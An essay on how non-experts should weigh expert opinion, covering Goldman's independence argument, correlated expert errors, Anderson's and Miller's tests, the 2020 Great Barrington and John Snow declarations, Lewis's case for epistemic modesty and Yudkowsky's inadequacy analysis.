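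P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

where P means "the probability that" and the vertical bar means "given that". If X would believe the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4. Now a second expert, Y, says that they believe it too. To find the likelihood ratio of the two opinions together, we multiply the first ratio by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

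If Y worked separately and is as reliable as X, this second ratio is also 4, and the two opinions together have a ratio of 16. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y will always agree, whether the claim is true or false. The second ratio is then 1, and the total stays at 4. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y adopts X's opinions only four times in ten, but just as often when they are false as when they are true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

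| How Y forms an opinion | Y agrees with X if the claim is true | Y agrees with X if it is false | Ratio for both opinions | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |
| Copies X four times in ten | 40% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| Copies X, but catches half of X's errors | 100% | 50% | 8 | 89% |

The last row adapts an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, in which a student checks a friend's answers in a logic exam before copying them. This case is probably the most realistic of the four for science. A researcher hears a colleague's reasons, looks for a flaw and doesn't find one. The researcher's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent study would be, but it is still some evidence, because they could have found a mistake.

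Goldman concludes that near-unanimity is good evidence if the experts are at least partly independent, but that a modest majority may not be. Suppose ten experts who all follow one leader support a claim, and two who worked separately reject it. The ten count as one independent opinion. If we start from even odds and each independent opinion shifts them by a factor of 4, the odds become 4 to 16, a 20% chance that the claim is true. Goldman also rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that we should presume experts are independent until we learn otherwise. People in the same field have often had the same teachers and read the same books, even if they have never influenced one another.

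### Followers who choose whom to follow

Goldman argues that a follower's agreement with an expert adds no evidence beyond the expert's own opinion. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that this is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with the case of a weather forecaster. If several sensible people rely on a particular forecaster because they know her record, their agreement with her should make us more confident in what she says. They may be good at telling who can predict the weather even though they can't predict it themselves, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.

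Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be unusually well placed to know which colleagues to believe. Their choice of these colleagues over the dissenters is therefore itself evidence.

Goldman and Coady are both partly right, and Barnett's account makes it fairly clear where. Barnett's test is whether we could have predicted the agreement. If we don't yet know what the forecaster's followers think of her, we learn from their accepting her forecast that they judged her reliable, but we learn nothing more from hearing them repeat tomorrow's forecast if we already know that they trust her completely.

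This helps in judging the 113 signatures on Köhler's reply on nitrogen oxides. The signatures were evidence that he had persuaded many doctors. But treating lungs does not make someone a good judge of who understands air pollution studies, so the signatures added little evidence beyond his own opinion. Real specialists can also pass on a mistake without checking it, as they did for decades with a wrong figure for the size of airborne particles.

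### Errors that experts share

Experts can make the same mistake without copying one another. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from the way it walks, and one person, Dawn, who goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should consider male and female equally likely. Even if the millions have never met, they were bound to agree because they all used the same method, so their answers count as only one piece of evidence, like the ten copies of the invented coffee study.

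There is a simple formula for how much this matters when experts estimate a number, such as the percentage of infected people who die. Suppose that n experts each make an estimate, and that the variance of each one's error (its average squared size, if the experts have no overall tendency to guess high or low) is σ². If the errors are independent, the average of all the estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. If instead every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

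σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

We can then ask how many independent experts would do equally well. Setting this variance equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 100 experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the group is equivalent to about 9 independent experts (100/10.9). Adding another 100 experts of the same kind raises that only from 9.2 to 9.6, and it can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 when the correlation r is 0.1. But if the second 100 came from a field with equally good estimates and errors unrelated to the first group's, the two groups would be equivalent to about 18 independent experts. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published a similar analysis in 1985.

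Nobody knows r very precisely, and we cannot infer it from how often experts agree, since good experts agree partly because they are right. As Barnett points out, two people who are each right five times in six will agree on at least two-thirds of yes-or-no questions, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Agreement is weaker evidence when the experts' errors are correlated, and that correlation is likely to be high when they all rely on the same data or the same untested assumption.

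### When a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge

Anderson offers novices a more practical checklist with four parts. The first is expertise, which she ranks from lowest to highest: laypeople, scientists from other fields, active researchers in the field, and the field's leaders. The second is honesty, which a conflict of interest or a history of plagiarism or misrepresentation would call into question. The third is what she calls epistemic responsibility: submitting work to peer review, sharing data and answering criticism. The last is whether the trustworthy experts agree. She thinks laypeople should suspend judgement until those experts agree, and then accept their view even if a handful of dissenters remain.

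Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply such criteria, and demonstrates it with global warming. That example is unusually favourable because, by the time she wrote, researchers had surveyed climate scientists' opinions and plenty of people had summarised the results for the public. A reader with a question about a virus discovered six months ago may find no survey, and "suspend judgement" is not much help to someone who has to decide this week whether to visit their grandmother.

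Boaz Miller, another philosopher, added a further question in 2013, which was why the experts agree. They might have a common bias or a common enemy, or they might just have been lucky. Miller argued that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he proposed three conditions:

- **Social calibration:** the researchers share standards of evidence and use their terms in the same way, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
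- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** several different kinds of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests, which makes a shared bias a less likely explanation.

The consensus that smoking causes lung cancer did well on the second and third conditions. Studies of patients, experiments on animals and changes in the disease over time all supported it, and each had different weaknesses. The consensus was also diverse, because it included people who had good reason to hope for a different answer. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured North American laboratories and talked to researchers, some of whom worked in the industry. They reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

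Miller's conditions are harder to check than a credential, but a reader can at least ask whether the evidence is all of one kind. Different kinds of evidence and different interests both help reduce r in the formula.

### Experts outside their own field

Many contrarians have excellent credentials in another subject. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who championed the health benefits of vitamin C against the judgement of medical experts. Epistemic trespassing, or judging questions outside one's own expertise, is sometimes justified. People who understand science can reasonably dismiss astrology without learning to cast a horoscope, because they have good reason to think astrologers' methods don't work.

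Experts also find it hard to avoid trespassing on other fields when a question spans several. Lockdowns raise such a question, and epidemiologists and economists both trespass if they try to answer it alone.

Outside critics of epidemiology usually defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over, and there is some evidence for this. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that two years of graduate training in psychology or medicine at the University of Michigan improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while training in law or chemistry did not. But the researchers tested fairly simple skills, such as noticing that a sample is too small, and settling a dispute in another science takes much more than that.

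Other parts of a statistical analysis depend on knowing the subject. In 1971 Jacob Yerushalmy, a biostatistician, pointed out that among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked were more likely to survive than those whose mothers did not. He took this as a reason to doubt that smoking harmed babies. The figures were sound, but smoking itself makes babies smaller. When a non-smoker's baby is very small, the cause is more likely to be something worse, such as a birth defect, so Yerushalmy was comparing the smokers' babies with an unusually sick group. Comparing like with like is normally good practice, and to see why it misleads with birth weight, an analyst has to know why babies are born small, which the figures alone don't show. Yerushalmy had long experience with medical data and was still misled, so an outsider could easily make the same mistake.

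Ballantyne and Dunning suggest that skills transfer less well the further people move from their own field. Anderson likewise ranks a statistician who is judging a field's statistics above other outside scientists but below people trained in the field. That ranking seems about right for Gelman, who was checking a calculation, but too high for Fisher, who was proposing a rival cause.

### Whether novices can use these tests at all

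Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't judge experts, at least not in any depth, because doing so takes the expertise they lack. Goldman's point about independence is hard for a novice to apply because every scientist depends on others. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory without retesting it, and co-authors on a large study often can't check one another's work. To say that experts defer to one another too much, a novice would have to know how much deference is healthy in that field. A novice also can't easily tell whether a dissenter's papers get few citations because they are bad or because the majority has united against the dissenter.

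Levy sees the same problem with the other sources of evidence. Contrarians may take money from industry, and mainstream scientists need grants. Experts even disagree about what happened in the past. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but there is also evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall during recessions. If specialists can't settle that, a novice has little hope of deciding who was right about the harms of lockdowns. Levy concludes that novices who try to judge between experts are trespassing in their own way. In his view, we use the tests to extend trust we already have, for instance from a university to its professors, and people who trust unreliable institutions do the same.

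*Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) offers some support for this. Drawing on work by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, it points out that people already consider a source's past performance and motives, as well as majority opinion, much as Goldman recommends. But people also ask whether a message fits what they already believe, so two people could conscientiously apply similar tests and end up trusting opposite experts.

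Levy's objection is strongest when a dispute has gone on for years with distinguished people on both sides. He says that if a track record could settle such a dispute, it would usually have done so already. That may be true for society, but an individual often comes across a dispute long after most of the experts have made up their minds. Anyone confused by Köhler's debate, for example, could have looked up where the relevant researchers stood. This requires trusting whoever reported their positions, so Levy is right that a person must already trust someone to use the tests, but it doesn't require deep knowledge of how the field works. The tests only need to shift the odds, so a rough check with a likelihood ratio of 3 is worth making even if the person making it couldn't defend it against a determined critic.

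### The two declarations of October 2020

The pandemic produced a hard case for all of these tests. In the Great Barrington Declaration of 4 October 2020, Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya proposed "focused protection", under which governments would shelter people at high risk while everyone else went back to normal life. About ten days later, 31 researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum. They argued that a virus spreading freely among the young would inevitably reach the vulnerable, and that governments should suppress it until vaccines arrived.

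The two sides had similar credentials. In 2022 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, reported that 21 of the declaration's 47 leading signatories (about 45%) were among the most cited scientists in their fields, as were 15 of the memorandum's 34 (about 44%). Ioannidis was not neutral, since he had worked with Bhattacharya on the Santa Clara survey, but other people can repeat the count. The count is a poor guide to who had relevant knowledge, however, because these signatories came from 30 different fields.

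The numbers of signatures were no more useful. The declaration's website eventually counted more than 900,000, mostly from members of the public, and the organisers checked them so loosely that journalists found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the medical signatories. The memorandum collected about 7,000 from scientists and health workers. We can't tell from either figure what share of the relevant experts agreed, since most of those experts signed nothing. The signatures were also far from independent, because everyone who signed was responding to a text that a few other people had written. The American Public Health Association and more than a dozen other health organisations also condemned the declaration, which was better evidence, though these were official positions rather than polls.

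Each side's interests gave a weak reason to doubt it. The Great Barrington Declaration was launched at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, although its writers said they took no money for it. Several of the scientists who wrote the John Snow Memorandum had spent months calling for strict measures and would have found it embarrassing to change their minds.

A non-specialist could learn more from the arguments. Focused protection depended on keeping the virus away from vulnerable people while it spread among everyone they lived with. The declaration gave a few examples, such as delivering groceries to retired people, and said that a detailed list, including measures for households with several generations, was possible, but it did not provide one. Although its authors added suggestions later, a reader with no knowledge of epidemiology could have noticed that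 the most important part of the plan was missing. The memorandum was too pessimistic when it said there was no evidence that infection gave lasting immunity. Later studies found that people who had recovered usually had good protection against severe illness for many months.

Track records also counted somewhat against the declaration. Gupta had said in May 2020 that the epidemic in Britain was largely on its way out, but by October infections and hospital admissions there were rising steeply. Bhattacharya had helped write the Santa Clara study, whose estimate was much less certain than the team had first suggested. These are only two cases, and Kulldorff had a strong record in a different area, detecting disease outbreaks and vaccine side effects.

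A careful novice in October 2020 would therefore have had moderate grounds to doubt that focused protection would work, almost none of them from credentials or signatures. The first vaccinations began that December, which favoured the memorandum's plan, because people who avoided the virus until they were vaccinated were much less likely to die of it. Whether this benefit justified closing schools for months is partly a question of values, which a novice cannot settle with Goldman's five sources.

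## The argument for deferring to expert consensus

Someone who knows that most of the relevant experts agree may still feel sure that the experts are wrong. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), argued that this feeling should count for almost nothing. Lewis, a former doctor who was studying the risk of biological catastrophes, wrote for effective altruists and rationalists. These two overlapping communities prize careful reasoning, but he thought they were far too ready to overrule specialists.

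Nearly everyone accepts some epistemic modesty. If you think the bins go out on Thursday and all your neighbours have put theirs out on Tuesday, you have probably got the day wrong. Lewis defends a much stronger version, in which your own conviction weighs no more than the opinion of one other person who is as well placed to judge as you are. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. When two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, neither has a reason to prefer their own answer.
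2. The average of several such people's opinions is usually closer to the truth than a single opinion.
3. On most questions that take years of study, experts are better placed than everyone else.
4. A person's opinion already sums up their reasons for it, so those reasons shouldn't count again when they compare it with other people's opinions.

If all four hold, a person should believe whatever the balance of expert opinion supports, even if the arguments against it seem strong to them. When experts are divided, nobody should be very confident.

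### Why an onlooker would say 0.6

Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees but disagree over whether a certain tree is an oak. After they have argued until each knows all of the other's reasons, Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. Lewis says Oliver should answer 0.6, halfway between them, because he has no reason to lean towards either.

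A little algebra supports this. Imagine thousands of trees about which Adam says 0.8 and Beatrice says 0.4, and let f be the share that turn out to be oaks. Score every answer by the squared gap between the probability and the truth, counting an oak as 1 and any other tree as 0. Someone who always answers p gets an average score of

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

and a lower score is better. If Adam and Beatrice are equally accurate on these trees, their scores are the same, which can happen only if 0.8 and 0.4 are equally far from f. So f must be 0.6. Adam and Beatrice each score 0.28, and Oliver scores 0.24.

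Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 0.6 too. Adam already used the leaves to reach 0.8, so the fact that he has seen them and Oliver hasn't is no reason for him to go above 0.6. If he moves to 0.6 and then goes back up to 0.7 because the leaves still look right to him, he is counting them twice and in effect giving his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's.

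Lewis admits that the midpoint isn't always right, particularly when people have different evidence. In an example he takes from Hal Finney, someone tosses two coins and shows one to you and the other to a friend. Both are heads. Each of you reports a probability of 1/2 that both coins are heads, so the average is 1/2. But anyone who had seen tails would have reported 0, so each of you can now be certain that they are both heads. Adam and Beatrice don't have this problem because they have shared all their evidence.

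### Larger groups and better judges

Favouring your own opinion reduces accuracy more in a larger group. Between two equals whose errors are unrelated, giving your own opinion 70% of the weight instead of half raises the variance of the error by only 16%. Among 100 such equals, giving your own opinion half of the weight makes the variance about 25 times what it would be with equal weights. If everyone's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is still about three times what it would be with equal weights.

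Experts usually judge questions in their field better than you do. Lewis compares the amateur to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, because once you have read the clock, reading the sundial adds practically nothing. How much you should defer depends on how much more accurate the experts are. When errors are unrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to their variance, so if a specialist's typical error is a third of yours, the specialist's view deserves nine times the weight of yours, which leaves yours with 10%. Against a panel equivalent to nine such specialists, your view gets just over 1%. An advantage that large is plausible for the effects of smoking, but much less plausible for a virus discovered last month.

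### People who think they are exceptions

Most people who reject a consensus would accept much of this but say that their own case is different. Some think they have found a decisive argument. In Lewis's example, a student learns in an introductory economics class that employers will sack anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum wage, and concludes that minimum wages are a mistake. But economists have all taken that class and are still divided about minimum wages, so they presumably know something the student doesn't. The same response applies to Köhler's argument about smokers. Researchers on nitrogen oxides all knew that people smoke, and a viewer should have wondered why this hadn't changed their minds.

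Other critics think they have evidence the experts haven't seen. They are sometimes right, because new findings take time to spread. More often, Lewis says, the experts know about the evidence and think it too weak to discuss, or it appears in literature the critic hasn't read, or it isn't really relevant to the question.

Critics also often argue that the experts are biased or incompetent. Lewis asks such critics how they are any better. Experts' poor record of prediction helps a critic only if the critic has a better one, and political bias may affect amateur economists as much as professionals. Even when a bias affects only the experts, they may still be more reliable than the critic. A drug company wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but they are easier to get if it does. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that they are right because the experts are flawed,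 but a serious flaw in a field is still a reason to be less sure of its conclusions.

Lewis compares even the most successful contrarians to venture capitalists, who back many failures for an occasional success. He thinks they are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. When one of them attacks a consensus, he thinks we should become somewhat less confident in it, but not so much that we switch sides. He gives no count of their successes and failures, so his estimate of their record is only an impression. Critics of modesty such as Eliezer Yudkowsky also think people can learn to recognise when experts are likely to be wrong.

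### Trying the argument on the experts

Lewis proposes a test for anyone who believes they have new evidence. They should predict how much it would change the experts' view, adopt that predicted view as their own, and then show the experts the evidence.

Suppose experts give a claim a 5% chance of being true. You think there is a 20% chance that your analysis would bring them up to 60%, and that otherwise they would stay at 5%. Your belief should then be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%, or 16%, even if you find the analysis nearly conclusive. If the experts read it carefully and stay at 5%, you should drop to about 5% and give your next analysis a lower chance of persuading them. Lewis also describes a bet, which he credits to Pablo Stafforini, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves significantly towards the contrarian's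 view, and otherwise the contrarian pays.

The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a similar rule for an adviser whose judgement you trust completely but who lacks some of your information. His example is a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe what you expect she would believe if she knew. In symbols,

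P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim, P stands for your probabilities, P′ for the adviser's, and X is your extra information. Elga thinks advisers who deserve such complete trust are rare, since even a good forecaster would lose it by predicting a rain of eggplants.

Experts can also fail to recognise a good argument. Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to many colleagues, who each independently reject it. Kelly thinks the mathematician should become less confident, because so many competent people rarely miss a sound proof. Yet the proof is sound, and it would have failed Lewis's test. A more common problem is that specialists don't have time to read everything strangers send them, so their silence is weak evidence against an argument.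 A detailed reply that the critic can't answer is much stronger evidence.

### Levy on lay research

Lewis leaves people free to examine the evidence as long as they put little weight on their own conclusions. Levy, in an article called *Do your own research!* (2022), argues that examining it is itself risky on questions where there is real expertise. He doesn't think contrarians are lazy. Some online groups that opposed masks, for example, held tutorials on analysing infection figures county by county. (Chinn's remark that people who like the slogan do rather little searching was about the general public.)

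Levy thinks the research itself leads these people astray. They find a lot of plausible but misleading material, and seeing through it takes such specialised skill that even a scientist in a neighbouring field may lack it. People who start out with a true belief are also at risk. A parent who correctly believes that a vaccine is safe may read thirty articles attacking it and be able to answer only ten. Even if the parent keeps believing the vaccine is safe, Levy would doubt that the belief still counts as knowledge, because the parent can't answer the other twenty.

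Levy makes an exception for what he calls shallow research, meaning reading reliable sources written for the public in order to find out whom to trust. Looking up Köhler's opponents on Wikipedia would qualify. He also thinks deeper research is worthwhile if it is exploratory rather than truth-directed, meaning that its purpose is to understand a subject rather than to find out whether something is so. In exploratory inquiry, people take the expert answer as very probably right and try to see how it works. Pupils do this when they test Hooke's law, which states that the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it. Their results often don't fit, and they sensibly conclude that they made a mistake. Levy recommends the same attitude to contrarian articles, and compares reading them to looking through a book of visual illusions.

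Levy calls this engaging "dogmatically", which makes it sound less reasonable than it is. Suppose half of all classroom tests of Hooke's law fail even though the law is true, and all would fail if it were false. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which makes hardly any difference if the odds against the law being false start at a million to one. Similarly, a lay reader who can't find the flaw in a clever article has learned little, because they would often miss a flaw if there was one. Levy accepts that failures to confirm the expert view can eventually count against it if they are numerous and varied. Variety matters because ten failures by a pupil who misreads the ruler are no stronger evidence than one.

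Levy goes too far when he claims that people rarely do better by relying on themselves than by relying on even unreliable authorities. He offers little evidence for this, and one of his own examples is Lysenkoism, a false theory that Soviet institutions promoted for political reasons, with disastrous results for farming. A farmer who ignored the theory and watched what grew might well have done better. Levy's more useful advice is to defer to an institution only when society's other institutions accept its claim to authority. By that standard, the CDC lost some of its authority on vaccines when many states turned to other groups for advice.

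### Deciding who is a peer

Critics object to each of Lewis's premises. The symmetry premise applies only to people who are equally good judges, whom philosophers call epistemic peers. Kelly (2006), adapting a term from Gary Gutting, counts people as peers if they are equal in qualities such as intelligence and thoroughness and have seen the same evidence and arguments. Hardly any two people meet this standard exactly. By Elga's standard, which is easier to apply, someone is your peer on a question if you think, before working out the answer, that the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed.

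Even by Elga's standard, people who disagree about many things will seldom regard each other as peers. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on abortion and needn't give Beth's view equal weight. Elga welcomes this result, because otherwise we would have to suspend judgement on almost every controversial subject.

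By the same reasoning, contrarians who think epidemiologists were wrong about masks, lockdowns and vaccines can refuse to treat them as peers on the next question. But reliability is easier to judge neutrally in epidemiology than in the ethics of abortion. Most contrarians accept that epidemiologists were right about smoking, for instance, and they can compare past forecasts with what happened. Elga also thinks his view, properly applied, requires far more deference than most people show.

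Philosophers also disagree about how people who are clearly peers should respond to each other's opinions. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines two equally capable doctors who have studied the same patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 65% confident in the alternative. He argues that it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that the colleague's opinion is just as reasonable and order the treatment anyway. Elga adds that if you were 70% sure you were right whenever you and an equally good judge of horse races named different winners, then after enough races you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever learning who had won.

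Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose you give a claim a probability of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and a peer who has misread the evidence gives it 0.8. If you both move to 0.5, your good reasoning has counted for no more than your peer's mistake. Kelly thinks people should consider both the original evidence and the opinions about it. That seems right in principle, but it is hard to apply, since the person who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure. For a lay reader facing a large consensus, Kelly's view and Elga's lead to nearly the same answer, because Kelly accepts that when enough peers have judged independently, their opinions outweigh almost everything else.

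### Borrowed and insincere opinions

Averaging works only if people report the opinions they formed independently. Suppose Beatrice takes Lewis's advice and announces 0.6 instead of 0.4. Charlie, a third peer, examines the tree and arrives at 0.4 before hearing from the others. The average of the three original opinions is about 0.53, but Charlie hears 0.8 from Adam and 0.6 from Beatrice and calculates 0.6, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. A large group could reach a consensus this way that few of its members would have reached alone.

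Lewis's solution is for everyone to track two numbers. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the evidence they have examined, before allowing for what others think, and their overall belief is what they believe after allowing for it. Beatrice's impression is 0.4 and her overall belief is 0.6. She should act on her overall belief but tell other people her impression, which is more useful to them.

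People may also hide their impressions. Levy points out that some experts depend on official sources for their work and others worry about their reputations. If 10% of a field openly dissents, the share who actually disagree is 50% if one dissenter in five speaks up, and 12.5% if four in five do. If there is no anonymous survey, a reader should trust a public consensus less where dissent could hurt an expert's work or reputation. But a contrarian who claims that most experts secretly agree with them needs evidence, because anyone could defend any claim that way.

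### Finding the right experts

Deferring to experts helps little when people disagree about who the experts are. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was possible. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Similarly, most people believe in God and most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are believers. Lewis discounts the public's view because people largely inherit their religion, and that of philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to choose that specialty. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, but someone who adjusted differently could get a very different number.

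One way to choose between groups of experts is to see who persuades whom when they talk to each other. Another is to see which group a third party with access to both relies on, as the American and German governments relied on the physicists. It can also help to divide a question into parts and find the experts on each. Some astronomers dismissed space travel because they doubted that a rocket could reach the necessary speed. They were experts on what speed was necessary, but rocket engineers knew better whether a rocket could reach it.

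Lewis concedes that all these choices make strong modesty work less well. This is probably the most serious practical objection to it, because people can pick the experts who already agree with them and believe they are being humble. The objection is much weaker when experts in the neighbouring fields all agree, as they do that smoking causes lung cancer.

### If everyone defers

If everyone deferred to the consensus, the community would never learn anything new. Someone has to examine the evidence and occasionally find that the consensus is wrong. Lewis again distinguishes impressions from overall beliefs. A researcher can develop an unpopular theory and argue for it in public while accepting that it is probably false. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who promotes his own models but says that as dictator he should carry out the policy most economists favour.

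Perhaps few people can work like this. Lewis admits that scientists might need to be overconfident to spend years on an idea that will probably fail, and suggests that others can weigh it soberly. But the problem mostly concerns researchers, since science loses very little when a parent with no new data follows the usual advice on measles vaccination. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, goes further and argues that even good original thinking is mostly thinking with other people, so philosophers should call the relevant virtue "intellectual interdependence" instead of "autonomy".

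Modesty can also make people slow to change their minds, because they wait for the experts to do so first. Lewis concedes this but replies that modest people also avoid adopting mistaken ideas, which he thinks are more common than correct ones that the experts have yet to accept.

### Modesty about modesty

Many epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, reject strong modesty, so it seems that a modest person should defer to them and stop being modest. Brian Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises this problem for the equal weight view, which requires people to move halfway towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees. If you are 90% confident in the equal weight view and a peer is 10% confident, following it lowers your confidence in the view itself to 50%.

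Christensen accepts conciliationism, the view that people should generally move towards peers who disagree with them. He told the online magazine 3:16 AM that the excellent philosophers who reject it do make him less confident, but admitted to being "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". Tomas Bogardus (2009) defends equal weight by distinguishing between what we know from reports and what we know by direct acquaintance. If that distinction allows people to keep believing whatever they can see directly to be true, it will be hard to deny the same to contrarians, who often say that they can simply see the experts' mistake.

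Lewis suggests that many opponents of modesty are defending a person's right to keep their opinion, not claiming that people who keep it will be more accurate. He adds that other respectable theories also have trouble when applied to themselves, and he exempts modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant. The exemption looks arbitrary, which is a fair reason to hold the strong version less confidently but not a reason to ignore experts. Even Kelly, a philosopher who rejects equal weight, thinks that a mathematician with a perfectly sound proof should have doubts when every colleague finds fault with it.

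## The argument for trusting independent analysis

Lewis assumes that experts are better placed than everyone else to answer most questions that take years of study. Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and decision theory, and many rationalists learned how to think about evidence from his essays. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that we have to check Lewis's assumption separately for each question. In his view, we can count on experts to have the right answer only where somebody gains by finding it and is free to act on it. Elsewhere the experts may still be right, but we shouldn't be surprised if they are wrong. He calls telling these situations apart inadequacy analysis.

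### Why share prices are hard to beat

Deferring to consensus makes most sense for the price of a widely traded share. Suppose your uncle hears that Google is developing self-driving cars and decides that its shares are too cheap. Thousands of professionals have heard the same news. If the shares were too cheap, any of them could make money by buying, and their buying would push the price up until it was right. They don't need anyone's permission to trade, and they soon find out whether they were correct.

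In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, Yudkowsky says that if he thought he saw an easy profit in such a market, he would first doubt his own reasoning. He compares the apparent profit to a $20 note that has apparently been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours. The note is probably fake or glued down.

House prices are less reliable than share prices. A trader who thinks a company's shares are too expensive can borrow some and sell them, which pushes the price down, then buy them back later. Nobody can do this with a house. If 10% of investors expect a boom and 90% expect a crash, the 10% can keep bidding prices up, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017). An ordinary person may correctly see that houses cost too much and have no way to profit from it.

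The same reasoning tells us what to infer when experts have never mentioned an idea. If there was a 95% chance that someone would already have discovered and publicised a treatment that works, hearing nothing about it divides the odds that it works by 20. If the chance was only 50%, hearing nothing merely halves them. (This assumes that nobody publicises treatments that don't work, so the real effect is smaller.)

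### Three ways for a mistake to last

The first kind of failure occurs when decision-makers don't gain from deciding well. Alexander illustrates this with invented scores for a central banker's reputation. Keeping money tight is the respectable choice, so the banker loses nothing if it fails.

| Policy | Economy does well | Economy does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 |

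Let q be the chance that the economy does well under tight money and p the chance under loose money. The banker's expected score is 10q for tight money and 20p − 10 for loose money, so loose money is better for the banker only if p exceeds (1 + q)/2. If q is 20%, p has to be above 60%, so a selfish banker would turn down a policy that raised the economy's chance of doing well from 20% to 55%. Drug regulators are in a similar position, because the public blames them more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

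In the second kind, someone knows the answer but can't get others to believe it. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car. Sellers of good and bad cars all say their cars run well, and the buyer can't tell which sellers are telling the truth.

Yudkowsky's medical example is babies whose intestines don't work and who must be fed through a vein. For decades American hospitals fed them a mixture whose fat came from soybean oil, and many developed liver disease. Doctors at Boston Children's Hospital tried fish oil instead. Of their 42 babies, 4 died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 who received soybean oil. The comparison was not randomized, but the difference was large. American regulators did not approve the fish oil product until 2018. A parent who read about it online before then would have found it among false warnings that doctors were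 poisoning children with vaccines, and would have had trouble knowing which to believe.

The third kind is a system that no single person can fix. In a simple model of research, a project needs a scientist who wants citations and a funder who wants prestige. Work that would save many lives but bring neither may never happen. One idealistic scientist could solve the problem if funders were eager to help, but not if the funders also have to change. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

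These explanations may be more elaborate than most failures need. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson, a computer scientist, admires the book but says that about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies ended at one person who could have solved the problem without giving anything up and chose not to. A bigger problem is that nearly every institution, including those that get the right answer, has some bad incentives. Yudkowsky admits that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism can build a case of this kind against almost anything. A bad incentive is therefore weak evidence of a mistake unless it pushes people towards the particular answer in dispute.

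### Rewards for overturning a consensus

A research field is partly like a stock market, because many researchers compete to make discoveries. But they can't correct an error just by betting against it, as traders can. They have to persuade editors, referees and colleagues, who may have spent years assuming the opposite.

People disagree about how strong the reward for dissent is. According to a discussion on the economist David Friedman's newsletter, Alexander thinks a scientific consensus is much weaker than a market because scientists who disagree can lose their jobs whether or not they are right. Someone in the discussion replied that scientists also have a strong incentive to overturn a consensus if they can prove their case, since that is how people win Nobel prizes.

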